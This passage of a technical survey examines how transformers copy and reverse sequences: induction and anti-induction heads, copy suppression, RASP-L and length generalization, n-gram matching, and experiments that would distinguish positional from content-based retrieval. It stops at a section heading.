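Ablation means removing part of a network to see what changes. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, contributed a finer version to the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His group replaced a head's attention with an idealized pattern and measured how much this restored of the performance lost when the head was deleted. In two-layer attention-only models, perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99 percent of what the previous-token head contributes. For the induction head, exact one-token matching, with the start of the text as a fallback, recovered about 65 percent. Matches on two tokens recovered another 10 percent, leaving about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

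*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) separates two ways in which first-layer heads could help, by affecting the output directly or by supplying information to the second layer. The experiment used a small transformer trained to 99.99 percent accuracy on an in-context learning task. With the second layer's attention and values held fixed, removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output lowered accuracy only to 99.98 percent. The same removal lowered accuracy more earlier in training, so the model had first relied on simpler first-layer rules and later stopped needing them.

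These experiments are evidence for the circuit in small models trained for the experiments. In 2025, Veitsman and colleagues studied the copy tasks themselves in pretrained models.

### Copy suppression and the name "anti-induction"

Some heads work against copying. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on prefix matching but had negative copying scores, and called them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) renamed them "anti-induction heads" and studied one head in GPT-2 small, L10H7, in detail.

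McDougall and colleagues describe how the head L10H7 suppresses copying. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a second "love". L10H7 responds to this prediction by attending to the "love" already in the text and lowering the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. When they ablated everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions over a large sample of web text.

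L10H7 also selects tokens differently from an induction head. At position 7 of K T B R, an induction head's query matches a token preceded by T. L10H7's query would match B, because earlier heads have already predicted B. Both heads attend to position 3, which explains why a suppressing head can score well on a prefix-matching test.

Copy suppression complicates ablation because removing a head that copies leaves later heads with less to suppress, and their smaller negative effect hides part of the damage. McDougall and colleagues measured this in sentences that name John and Mary and then have Mary give something away, so the model has to supply "John" as the recipient. After they removed the three main heads that copy the name, two suppressing heads accounted for 39 percent of the compensation by later parts of the model. A small drop in accuracy after an ablation may therefore understate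 how much the removed head normally contributes.

Veitsman and colleagues instead use "anti-induction" to mean retrieving the token *before* the earlier occurrence of the current token, as reverse copy requires. If K T B R appeared earlier and the current token is T, an induction head raises the probability of B. A suppressing head also reads B but lowers its probability, while a backward-retrieving head raises the probability of K.

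## Why unique tokens leave one place to look, 2023 to 2024

When a token occurs twice in the source, an induction head has two positions from which it could copy the next token. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Hattie Zhou and colleagues at Apple tested the effect of such repeats by training some transformers to copy sources whose tokens were all different and others to copy sources with many repeats. Veitsman and colleagues later used the same distinction to test pretrained models.

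### A language without position arithmetic

Zhou and colleagues wanted to predict on which tasks transformers show length generalization, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. They started from RASP, the language of the four-line reversal program, and removed operations that a transformer can represent but is unlikely to learn. They called the result RASP-L, for "learnable". A RASP-L program may check which of two positions comes first and step from a position to the next or previous one, but it may not add, subtract or divide positions. The second line of the reversal program breaks this rule by subtracting each index from the length.

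They banned this arithmetic because it depends on how a model represents positions. Training on inputs of 20 tokens may produce position vectors that support subtraction up to 20, but there is no reason to expect the same subtraction to work at 50.

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that a decoder-only transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a simple RASP-L program for the task must exist, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on longer inputs.

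Unique-token copy has a very short RASP-L program. The input consists of a start marker, the source, an end marker and then the start marker again. At each step, the program finds the first position preceded by the current token and writes the token it finds there. For K T B R, it goes through these steps:

| Current token | start | K | T | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token written next | K | T | B | R | end |

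At an ordinary separator, an induction head has no earlier occurrence to match. Repeating the start marker solves this problem because K then follows a marker that the program has already processed. The end marker follows R in the source, so the program also stops in the right place without being given the length.

### Copying with and without repeats

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with six layers, eight heads per layer and learned position vectors. For unique-token copy, they drew each source from an alphabet of 100 tokens without replacement. For repeated-token copy, they used only two tokens. Training lengths ranged evenly from 1 to a maximum. They counted an answer as correct only if every token was correct, ran each setting 20 times and reported the median.

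| | Unique-token copy | Repeated-token copy |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 100 tokens | 2 tokens |
| Trained up to length 40, tested at length 50 | Perfect | Failed |
| Summary score, 10 tokens beyond the training length | 96% | 0% |

The last row comes from Zhou and colleagues' overview of all their tasks, which may explain the small difference between "perfect" and 96 percent. In the conference version, they wrote that the models "completely fail" to generalize on repeated tokens.

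Zhou and colleagues argue that an induction head can copy unique tokens, while copying repeated tokens requires exact arithmetic on positions, which RASP-L does not allow. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not look inside the copying models. They also presented the conjecture as a way to predict which tasks generalize, not as a claim about what the trained weights compute.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the sources with repeated tokens draw on an alphabet of two tokens instead of 100. In a random two-token source of length 50, each token occurs about 25 times. The experiment did not test the much milder case of a source with one repeated token.

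In *Beyond Memorization*, Cheng (2025) challenged the conjecture itself. Cheng generated short RASP-L programs automatically, selected 137 of them as tasks on sequences of zeros and ones, and trained a six-layer transformer on each. The models were almost perfect at the training lengths and scored close to zero at most other lengths. Some produced the right tokens but did not stop. In one task, the model had to find the most frequent input token and write it once for every input token. At lengths 41 to 50, its score rose from 0 to 93 percent when Cheng fixed the output at the correct length.

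Cheng also inserted unique words among the tokens so that a content search could use them as landmarks, but this did not help. However, Cheng's programs turn a whole input into a whole output, while the conjecture is about programs that produce one token at a time, a limitation Cheng acknowledged. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a broad reading of the conjecture than against the induction-head explanation of unique-token copy.

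### Two tokens that follow T

Suppose the source is K T B T R, and the model has copied K and T and now has to write B:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | K | T | B | T | R | sep. | K | T |
| Token before | start | K | T | B | T | R | sep. | K |

A head at position 8 that searches for "preceded by T" gives positions 3 and 5 the same score. Softmax then splits its attention equally between them, and the head raises the logits of B and R by similar amounts. Preferring one match does not solve the problem. The RASP-L program always takes the first match, so it writes K T B T B T B and never reaches R. A program that took the last match in the source would write K T R and stop, leaving out two tokens.

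Matching the last two tokens solves the problem. At position 8 they are K T, and only position 3 comes right after K T in the source. When the model reaches the second T, the last two tokens are B T, which R follows in the source. With a source such as K T B K T R, the model would need to match three tokens, because K T occurs twice.

### Matching the last several tokens

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, generalized this to runs of $n$ tokens, called $n$-grams. Their algorithm stores the preceding $n$-gram at every source position, compares these $n$-grams with the last $n$ tokens of the output, and copies the token at the matching position. They proved that a two-layer transformer can implement this algorithm.

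The first layer has to record which tokens came before and in what order. Jelassi and colleagues used an encoding they call Hard-ALiBi, in which some heads can see only the last few positions and the others have no positional limit. A head that sees the last $t$ positions and attends to them equally computes the average of their token vectors, $h_t$. This average loses the order, but the feed-forward step can recover it from the difference between two heads:

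$$(t+1)\,h_{t+1} - t\,h_t = x_{i-t}$$

Here $x_{i-t}$ is the vector of the token $t$ places before position $i$. For example, at the second T in K T B T R, doubling the average of B and T and then subtracting T leaves B. With enough such heads, the layer can store the last $n$ tokens separately and in order.

The second layer compares the stored $n$-grams token by token and adds up the results. A complete match scores $n$, and any other position scores less. Multiplying all scores by a large constant makes softmax put nearly all its weight on the complete match.

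The content-based algorithm cannot match $n$ tokens at the start of the copy because the output does not yet contain that many. It therefore copies the first $n$ tokens by position, using flags that count places from the start of the source and from the separator.

The algorithm makes no mistakes if no $n$-gram occurs twice in the source. For a random source of length $L$ from an alphabet of $D$ tokens, Jelassi and colleagues bounded the chance of a repeated $n$-gram:

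$$p < \frac{L^2}{D^n}$$

The numerator reflects the number of pairs of places that could match, and $1/D^n$ is the chance that a given pair does. With 26 letters and a source 1,000 letters long, the bound is 8.4 percent for five-letter matches and 0.3 percent for six-letter matches. Each extra letter divides the bound by 26, so the match length has to grow only with the logarithm of the source length. The theorem covers source lengths from $2n$ to $D^n$ and requires vectors whose size grows in proportion to $n \log D$.

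When sources use only two different tokens, the match has to be much longer. A string of 50 contains 46 runs of five tokens, but only 32 different runs exist, so at least one must recur. The model would have to match 18 tokens to push the bound below 1 percent at this length. So repeated tokens do not strictly require the arithmetic on positions that Zhou and colleagues suggested. However, an 18-token match is a lot to learn from sources of at most 40 tokens, and sources of 18 or fewer offer no practice.

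### What trained models match on

Jelassi and colleagues also trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 50 letters. Letters could repeat, and had to in strings longer than 26. They tested the models on strings of up to 1,000 letters. The transformer with Hard-ALiBi copied almost perfectly even at that length. Accuracy declined gradually with ordinary ALiBi or no positional encoding, and the transformer with RoPE did much worse. An LSTM and Mamba, a newer design that also has a fixed-size memory, fell to zero accuracy on strings not much longer than those in training.

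To find out how the Hard-ALiBi model copied, Jelassi and colleagues took a random string and overwrote one $n$-gram with another from the same string, so that the same run of letters occurred twice, usually with different letters after it. The duplicate should confuse a model that matches runs of that length or shorter, but not one that counts positions. Accuracy stayed about the same for duplicates of up to four letters and began to fall at five, so the model apparently matched about five letters.

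Its accuracy on ordinary random strings agrees with this. About 96 percent of random 1,000-letter strings contain no repeated run of five letters, but only about a third contain no repeated run of four, so a model that relied on four-letter matches would have failed on most of them. Jelassi and colleagues found that the model had nearly the same accuracy as a perfect five-letter matcher.

The architecture may have made this method easier to learn. The best version restricted six heads per layer to the most recent positions, which makes it easy to match on the last few letters. The duplicate test covered only Hard-ALiBi, so it does not show how the models with other encodings copied.

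With repeated tokens, Zhou and colleagues found no generalization at 10 tokens beyond the training length, while Jelassi and colleagues found it at 20 times the training length. The studies used different alphabets and positional encodings, and neither isolates the effects of these differences. The contrast still shows that "repeated-token copy" covers tasks of very different difficulty. In a 26-letter alphabet, the few letters before a repeated letter usually distinguish it from its other occurrences, which is often not true of bits.

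A transformer can also copy repeated tokens by position alone, moving them one place at a time. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, used a transformer that runs the same block of layers several times. To copy $n$ tokens, it moves the whole source one place to the right $n$ times. In K T B T R, five moves take K from position 1 to the separator at position 6, where the model has to predict the first token of the copy. The other letters move to the next four positions. The repeated T is not a problem because the model never compares letters.

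This method needs more passes for longer sources, but an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. It also produces the whole answer at once. Fan and colleagues noted that no RASP-L program is known for copying arbitrary strings one token at a time.

### How often a random string has no repeats

An experimenter who wants unique tokens usually has to enforce uniqueness. If each of $L$ tokens comes at random from an alphabet of $D$, the chance that all of them differ is

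$$P = \prod_{i=0}^{L-1}\left(1 - \frac{i}{D}\right)$$

Each factor is the chance that the next token avoids all the earlier ones. This is the calculation behind the well-known birthday problem, and the chance falls quickly as the source grows:

| Tokens in the source | Alphabet | Chance of no repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 | 79% |
| 10 | 26 | 14% |
| 50 | 100 | About 3 in 10 million |
| 50 | 50,000 | 98% |
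| 1,000 | 50,000 | About 0.004% |

Zhou and colleagues therefore could not have relied on chance to get 50 unique tokens from their alphabet of 100, and had to draw without replacement. With a vocabulary of 50,000, about the size many language models have used, short random sources almost never contain repeats. The chance of having no repeats falls to one half at about 260 tokens. Ordinary text repeats tokens far sooner, because words such as "the" are so common.

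### The costs of uniqueness

Drawing tokens without replacement limits the length of the source to the size of the alphabet, which is 26 for single letters. This restricts tests of length generalization, because a model trained on up to 20 letters can be tested on only six longer lengths. A larger alphabet raises the limit, but each token must then appear often enough in training for the model to learn to match and copy it.

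Uniqueness also helps the model in a way that doesn't involve retrieval. Because each token appears only once, a model that knows which tokens the source contains, but not their order, can rule out the ones it has already written and guess among the rest. After K, T and B, only R is left, so the model gets the last token right without looking up any position.

The success rate of this guess depends on how the experimenter runs the test. If the experimenter supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, the chance of a correct guess is $1/L$ for the first token, $1/(L-1)$ for the next, and so on up to 1 for the last. The average is

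$$\frac{1}{L}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

If the model instead continues from its own guesses, it produces the source tokens in random order. A random order puts one token in its correct place on average, so the average share of correct tokens falls to $1/L$. In both cases, the chance of getting the whole copy right is 1 in $L!$, the number of possible orders.

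| Source length | Tokens correct, earlier tokens supplied | Tokens correct, model's own output | Whole copy correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 25% | 1 in 24 |
| 10 | 29% | 10% | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 50 | 9% | 2% | Practically never |

A model that guesses the order could therefore score 52 percent per token on four-letter sources. Scoring the whole copy, as Zhou and colleagues did, makes the effect of guessing negligible except on very short sources. A researcher who scores single tokens should compare the accuracy at each position with the guessing rate for that position, since the last token is far easier to guess than the first.

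### One answer position, two ways to reach it

When tokens are unique, only one position is correct, and a researcher can check whether a head attends to it. But in forward copy, a head can find that position either by searching for content or by attending a fixed distance back. The fixed distance works on every training example if all the sources have the same length.

An informal experiment with toy transformers shows how easily a model can learn such a shortcut. Each 24-letter training sequence was one random six-letter block written four times, as in ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF, so the next letter was always five places behind the current one. The models had one or two attention layers and between 5,000 and 10,000 parameters.

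One of the single-layer models had smeared keys, the change that Olsson and colleagues made to let one layer match on the preceding token. It could have searched by content, but its weights and attention patterns suggested that it used a simpler rule. Two of its four heads copied the letter five places back, and the other two lowered the probability of the last few letters, a form of the elimination described above. Elimination hurt predictions on blocks with doubled letters, such as AABBCC, where the average loss rose from 1.24 to 2.31.

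On ordinary test sequences, a two-layer model had a similar loss of 1.40. The two models differed when the first 12 letters were all different, as in XYZRSTABCDEF, which never happened in training. Over the next 12 letters, the single-layer model had a slightly lower loss when the sequence continued with ABCDEF (0.73), as a rule of looking five places back would predict, than when it started again from XYZRST (0.99). The two-layer model had a much higher loss when the sequence continued with ABCDEF (6.42) than when it started again (0.73). The two-layer model's rule is less clear, but the two models had learned different rules from the same data.

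### Varying length, start and tokens

A copy experiment can block such shortcuts through its training data, most importantly by varying the length of the source. If lengths run from 1 to 40, no single distance fits all examples, so a head that always reads four places back fails on most of them. In a counting task, Zhou and colleagues trained models to write all the numbers between two given ones. Models trained on a range of lengths generalized to longer sequences, while models trained on a single length did not generalize at all.

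The source's starting position should vary too. If it is always position 1, a model with learned position vectors can tie the $k$-th output to the vector for position $k$. Vectors for later positions may also get no training, so the model could fail on longer inputs simply because it has never used those positions. Zhou and colleagues avoided both problems by filling each training input with several independent copy examples and shifting the whole input by a random amount. They tested on single, unshifted examples.

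When examples are packed together, however, tokens are unique within each source but not within the whole input. With sources of up to 40 tokens from an alphabet of 100, an input of 512 tokens holds roughly a dozen examples, and by the end a given token will have appeared in about two earlier examples. The model has to ignore those earlier matches, for instance by preferring the most recent one. The RASP-L program, which takes the first match, would often copy from the wrong example.

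The tokens and their order should also be new in each example, so that a model cannot learn that B usually follows T. Zhou et al. and Jelassi et al. both generated new random sources throughout training instead of reusing a fixed set. An alphabet of 100 allows about $6 \times 10^{19}$ sources of ten different tokens, so a model will almost never see the same one twice.

Random order matters even when the letters differ between examples. If every source were in alphabetical order, such as B K R T, a model could succeed by writing whichever remaining source letter comes next in the alphabet. Zhou and colleagues give this rule as a one-line RASP-L program for sorting. A model that learned it would copy every training example correctly but output B K R T when given K T B R.

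These precautions prevent a model from relying on a fixed distance, fixed positions or memorized pairs, but it can still compute the length of each source and use that to determine where to read.

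## What reversing the output changes

A head that counts positions and a head that searches by content attend to the same place in forward copy, but they should attend to different places in reverse copy. Reversing the output changes how far back the answer is and, because of the causal mask, where a search by content has to end.

### How far back the answer lies

Suppose the source occupies positions 1 to $N$ and a single separator stands at position $N+1$. The model predicts the first output token from the separator, and in general it predicts output token $k$ from position $N+k$. The answer position is $k$ in forward copy and $N+1-k$ in reverse copy, which gives these offsets:

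$$\text{forward: } (N+k)-k = N \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } (N+k)-(N+1-k) = 2k-1$$

For K T B R, $N$ is 4:

| Output token $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position the model predicts from | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Forward: answer and its position | K, 1 | T, 2 | B, 3 | R, 4 |
| Forward offset | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reverse: answer and its position | R, 4 | B, 3 | T, 2 | K, 1 |
| Reverse offset | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

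Adding an M to the end of the source raises the forward offset to 5 at every step. The reverse offsets are still 1, 3, 5 and 7, followed by 9 at the extra step. The forward offset therefore depends only on the length of the source, while the reverse offset depends only on how many tokens the model has written.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's recurrent networks showed the opposite pattern because their decoder numbers its output from 1. A decoder-only transformer continues the numbering of the source, which adds $N$ to every output position. As a result, the offset between an output token and its source token depends on $N$ in forward copying but not in reverse copying.

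A relative encoding lets a head select a token by its distance. In forward copy, the distance is the same for every output token, but an earlier layer first has to compute $N$. In reverse copy, the distance grows by two at each step, and an earlier layer has to compute $k$, for example from the distance to the separator, which is $k-1$.

The two rules should also fail differently on sources longer than those in training. Suppose a model trains on sources of up to 40 tokens and then receives one of 50. Forward copy needs an offset of 50 for every token, which no training example had. Reverse copy needs new offsets only for the last ten tokens. The first 40 use offsets of 1 to 79, which all occurred in training, so a model that reversed purely by relative distance could get those tokens right before it failed.

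An absolute encoding lets a head select a numbered position. For a source of $N$ tokens, a head at position $p$ has to read position $p-N$ in forward copy and $2N+1-p$ in reverse copy, so both directions require the source length. At position 7, for example, a forward copy reads position 3 if the source has four tokens and position 2 if it has five. A reverse copy reads position 2 with four source tokens and position 4 with five.

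If all strings have the same length, the attention head can learn a fixed list of position pairs, and reversal needs no more pairs than copying. Veitsman and colleagues note that such a list can copy strings of any single length, but that a construction covering every length up to a maximum needs a larger model as the maximum rises.

### The anti-induction circuit

A search by content needs neither $N$ nor $k$, because it starts from the token the model has just written. Veitsman and colleagues reasoned that if transformers have a circuit for retrieving the next token, a mirror-image circuit for retrieving the previous one should also be possible. They called it the anti-induction circuit.

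The reverse-copy circuit begins with the same previous-token head as the induction circuit. In K T B R, this head stores at position 4, which holds R, the information that the preceding token was B. After the model writes R at position 6, it must predict B next. An anti-induction head in a later layer attends from position 6 to the earlier R at position 4, retrieves the stored information, and raises the logit of B.

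Both circuits use the same note in different ways. With $e_R$ for the vector of R and $n_B$ for the note about B, and leaving out positional terms and scaling, the anti-induction head's score for position 4 and the value it reads there are

$$s_{6,4} = (W_Q e_R)\cdot(W_K e_R) + (W_Q e_R)\cdot(W_K n_B), \qquad v_4 = W_V e_R + W_V n_B$$

The first product compares R with R and has to be large. The second compares R with the note about B and should have little effect. In the induction circuit, the second product has to be large instead. The value is also reversed, since an induction head passes on the token at the position it reads and drops the note, and an anti-induction head does the opposite.

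The note must be distinguishable from the token, or position 4 would hold B and R with nothing to show which came first. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes the note as a transformed version of the earlier token's vector. In the induction circuit, the key matrix has to undo this transformation to find a match, while in the anti-induction circuit, the value and output matrices have to undo it to produce the right logit. Veitsman and colleagues used this difference to test the circuits with path patching, which replaces the signal along one route inside a model. They removed the note from the keys to disable induction and from the values to disable anti-induction.

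The head attends to R instead of B because of the causal mask. To find B at position 3 by searching for R, the head would need position 3 to carry a label such as "followed by R". The mask prevents this by stopping position 3 from attending to position 4, where R is. An encoder has no such mask, so it could label B with the token that follows it and reverse a sequence with an exact mirror image of the induction circuit.

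### Matching the current position by mistake

In the anti-induction circuit, a head that searches for the current token also finds it at the current position. When the model has written R and B and predicts from position 7, B occurs at positions 3 and 7. The note at position 3 is T, the correct answer, but the note at position 7 is R, which the model has already written. An induction head avoids this problem when tokens are unique, because it compares the current token with notes, and no token follows itself.

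The anti-induction head therefore has to attend more to the source than to the output. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes one first layer that could make this possible. The model had four layers with one head each and learned to reverse sources of unique tokens drawn from 151 possible values. Its first-layer head attends to the previous token and gives extra weight to the separator. As a result, every position stores its predecessor, and positions after the separator also store the separator. A later head could use the stored separator to ignore the output positions. The simplified program extracted from the model solved 99 percent of the test cases.

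At the separator, however, matching the current position gives the right answer. The separator has no earlier occurrence, and its own note is R, the first token of the reverse copy. Forward copy needs a separate rule for its first token. The last step needs no special search either. Once the model has written K, the note at the source's K is the opening marker, which can serve as a signal to stop.

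### Answer position and matching position

Judging from how the two circuits work, their attention maps should differ, and an experimenter could check this. The inference assumes that each kind of retrieval uses the simplest version described here.

| | Forward copy, predicting B from position 7 | Reverse copy, predicting B from position 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Positional retrieval attends to | B at position 3, 4 back | B at position 3, 3 back |
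| Content-based retrieval attends to | B at position 3, 4 back | R at position 4, 2 back |

In forward copy, both kinds of retrieval attend to the answer position. In reverse copy, positional retrieval still attends to the answer position, but anti-induction attends to the matching position, one place to the right. The matching position is $2k-2$ places back, so its offset is always even, while the answer's offset is always odd. This difference is hard to see if attention spreads over neighboring positions, so the test requires attention concentrated on a single position.

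The usual scores for copying heads would miss a positional reversal. Veitsman and colleagues measured how much attention each output token gives to the same token in the source (anti-induction) or to the token after it (induction). Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, wrote similar scores as formulas. If $t_i$ is the position of the $i$-th token in the second copy and $m_i$ is its position in the source, the scores are averages of

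$$A_{t_i,\,m_{i+1}} \;\text{ (induction)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_{t_i,\,m_i} \;\text{ (anti-induction)}$$

where $A_{t,m}$ is the attention from position $t$ to position $m$. In reverse copy, the answer is at $m_{i-1}$, the position before the match. A head that always read the answer position would score close to zero on both measures. Detecting it would require a third score, the average of $A_{t_i,\,m_{i-1}}$ over a reversed output.

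Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short synthetic snippets. In one condition, each snippet consisted of 20 random tokens, a space and the same tokens in reverse. Anti-induction scores stayed near zero in all the models, and the highest, about 0.04, occurred in a model trained on forward snippets. The highest induction scores were close to 1 in the two smaller sizes and below 0.5 in the largest.

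Sabry and Belz concluded that explicit training on reversed snippets did little to create anti-induction heads. But their probes were forward copies of 500 tokens, and a head that attends to the matching position only while the model is reversing a sequence would score low on them. All the reversed snippets also had the same length, with offsets running from 1 to 39 in steps of two, so a model could have learned them by position. Sabry and Belz did not measure accuracy on reversal, so it is unclear whether the models learned to reverse at all.

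### Matching by content, then stepping back

A model could also combine the two kinds of retrieval, as in the pointer arithmetic that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2. For reverse copy, the model would need to move one position back from the matching token instead of one position forward.

With the source K T B R, an early head at position 6 would find the source's R at position 4 and bring back the number 4. A later head would subtract one and read B at position 3. The causal mask allows this because position 3 needs no information about the token after it. The later head attends to the answer position, as a purely positional head would, but it depends on the early head finding R by content.

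The early head's attention map doesn't settle the question either. It shows that the head attends to the matching position, as an anti-induction head does, but not whether the head retrieves the predecessor or the position. Even if a later head attends to the answer position, it may not use the early head's output, and could still be locating the answer by counting from the separator.

Measuring how strongly a head responds to context would not distinguish these routes. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) compares what each head adds to the state with a prediction based on the average attention between pairs of tokens. Heads that deviated strongly from this prediction included both positional heads and heads that track content.

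### Copy and reverse at a fixed length of 16

Attention maps are easier to interpret in a model too small to use some of these routes. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on copy, reverse and several arithmetic tasks. They wanted to explain why the loss often stays high for a while and then falls abruptly.

Gopalani and Hu's standard model had one layer, one head and absolute position vectors. They mention a second layer for two other tasks but not for copy or reverse, so the models for copy and reverse presumably had one layer. The standard model used linear attention, which omits the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. Each source had exactly 16 tokens, drawn at random with repeats from 16 values, and every training step used 256 new sequences.

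These sources almost always contain repeats. The chance that all 16 tokens differ is $16!/16^{16}$, or about 1 in 880,000. A head that searched for the most recently written token and chose at random among its occurrences in the source would pick the right one about 64 percent of the time.

Gopalani and Hu published an attention map for each trained model, with the largest entries highlighted. They described both maps as interpretable but did not say in the text which source positions the outputs attend to. For their main task, adding neighboring numbers, they reported that each output attends to the input tokens needed to compute it. A comparable result here would be that each output attends to the source token it must reproduce, in both copying and reverse copying.

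The architecture and the data are stronger evidence than the maps. Anti-induction needs an earlier layer to store each token's predecessor, and the mixed route needs an earlier layer to find the match. A one-layer model can do neither, but it can learn 16 fixed pairs of positions, which repeated tokens do not affect. If the models had one layer, their success on both tasks points to positional retrieval. This is still an inference, because Gopalani and Hu did not test it by changing the tokens or positions.

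In both tasks, the loss plateaued very briefly before falling, and the plateau was shorter for copy than for reverse. During the plateau, the models tended to repeat the same token, and their internal states at different output positions became more alike. These effects were weaker than in the task of adding neighboring numbers, and weakest in copy. Gopalani and Hu suggested that reversal has a shorter plateau than addition because reversal is easier.

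In the addition task, they also tested what made learning slow. Attention to the right positions began to increase before the loss fell. Multiplying the attention at those positions by 10 during training sped up learning, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 slowed it. Starting with the final attention weights and embeddings also shortened training considerably, but starting with the final feed-forward weights did not remove the plateau. Learning where to attend was therefore a major bottleneck in addition, and it may have been one in copy and reverse too.

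The shorter plateau for copy is weak evidence that copying is easier to learn by position. If the position vectors start at random, they have no built-in order, and renumbering the source positions turns a reverse task into a copy task. The causal mask makes the two tasks slightly different within the source, but the source tokens are random, so the model cannot learn to predict them in either task. The two plateaus should therefore have similar lengths, and the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

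### Changes that separate the routes

An experimenter can find out which route a larger model uses by making the routes retrieve different tokens. The examples below start from the source K T B R with R already written, so the correct next token is B. The experimenter has to keep the written R fixed when changing the source, because if the model starts again on the changed source, every route can produce a correct reversal.

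Swapping T and R changes the source to K R B T. A positional head still reads position 3 and returns B. A head that searches for R now finds it at position 2 and returns the preceding token, K. The mixed route also returns K, because it finds R before it moves to the preceding token.

An experimenter can plant a duplicate by replacing T with R, which gives K R B R. After the model writes the first R, positional retrieval still returns B, but a search for R finds two source positions, preceded by K and B. A head that prefers the later match would also return B, so the experimenter should test the model again after it has written R B R. The correct token is then K, but that head would return B again. A head that prefers the earlier match would return K both times and fail the first test. Jelassi and colleagues used planted duplicates to test forward copying, and the same method works in reverse.

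Adding the same number to every position index is not enough to test a RoPE model, because the distances between tokens stay the same. With learned absolute positions, the shift would disrupt a fixed list of position pairs, unless the model had trained with random shifts, as in the experiments by Veitsman and colleagues.

Shifting the position indices unevenly works for both encodings. Suppose the source keeps indices 1 to 4, but the separator gets index 6 instead of 5 and the written R gets 7. A head that reads three places back now reads R at index 4. A head that learned the fixed pairs for four-token sources reads T at index 2. Anti-induction and the mixed route should still return B, because the distances within the source have not changed.

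Path patching can distinguish anti-induction from the mixed route, which none of these changes does. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) used it to measure how much of GPT-2's induction behavior the simple two-head circuit explains. For reverse copy, an experimenter could replace the information about B in the value at position 4 with information about M, a token that isn't in the source. Anti-induction would then return M, while the other two routes would still return B.

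| Change, with R already written | Positional | Anti-induction | Match, then step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | B | B |
| Swap T and R in the source | B | K | K |
| Replace T with a second R | B | K or B | K or B |
| Skip an index before the separator | R or T | B | B |
| Replace the stored note about B with M | B | M | B |

These predictions assume that a model uses a single route. A model that combines several may divide its probability between the predicted tokens, so the experimenter should record the probability of each and average over many random sources. The changed inputs are unlike anything in an ordinary copy dataset, so a model may fail on them for reasons unrelated to its route. Experimenters can check the test on models with a known mechanism, such as the word reverser that Mehta and colleagues built.

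## Which copy tasks extend to longer inputs, 2024 to 2025

Two models that copy equally well at their training lengths can still differ on longer inputs, depending on how they find each token. Zhou and colleagues had conjectured that transformers extend to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program exists for the task. But RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task could not be expressed in it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the conjecture with a theorem about an idealised form of training and tested the theorem's predictions on small models.

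### Idealised training

The theorem concerns a function $f$, such as "give the next token of the copy", and a series of transformers $T_1, T_2, T_3, \dots$, where $T_n$ can read up to $n$ tokens. The idealised learner knows the correct output for every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. Let $U_n$ be the set of transformers that reproduce all these outputs. The learner picks one whose complexity $\mathcal{R}$ is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible:

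$$\mathcal{R}(T_n) - \inf_{S \in U_n} \mathcal{R}(S) \le 1/n$$

The complexity $\mathcal{R}$ adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the rank of the value matrices, which limits how much a head can bring back. It leaves out the length of the vectors, because a model with one learned vector per position needs longer vectors to tell more positions apart. A last term penalizes attention that depends on position alone:

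$$\sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| p_1^\top K^\top Q\, p_j \right|^2$$

Here $p_j$ is the vector for position $j$, and each product is the part of an attention score that depends on the two positions but not on their tokens. Huang and colleagues require this part to depend only on the distance between the positions, so comparing position 1 with all the others covers every distance.

This term penalizes a previous-token head by the same amount for any $n$, because the head needs a large product only at a distance of one. For heads that copy by reading $N$ places back, the penalty grows with $N$ because they need large products at more distances. Ordinary training has no such term, but standard random initialization keeps the products small when the vectors are long. Huang and colleagues take this as a reason to expect a similar preference in practice.

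The theorem states that the learner eventually gets $f$ right at every length up to $n$, with $\mathcal{R}$ staying bounded, exactly when one fixed-size algorithm computes $f$ at all lengths. This algorithm is a "Limit Transformer", a mathematical object with finite weights and unlimited context. It can use position in two ways. Its position vectors may repeat with a fixed period, and its attention scores may include a distance term that is zero beyond some fixed range.

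The proof works because only finitely many such algorithms exist below any given complexity. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some input length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs reach that length. Past some length $N_0$, only correct algorithms remain. The theorem does not specify how large $N_0$ is, so a researcher cannot use it to determine whether training up to length 50 is enough.

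### The language C-RASP[pos]

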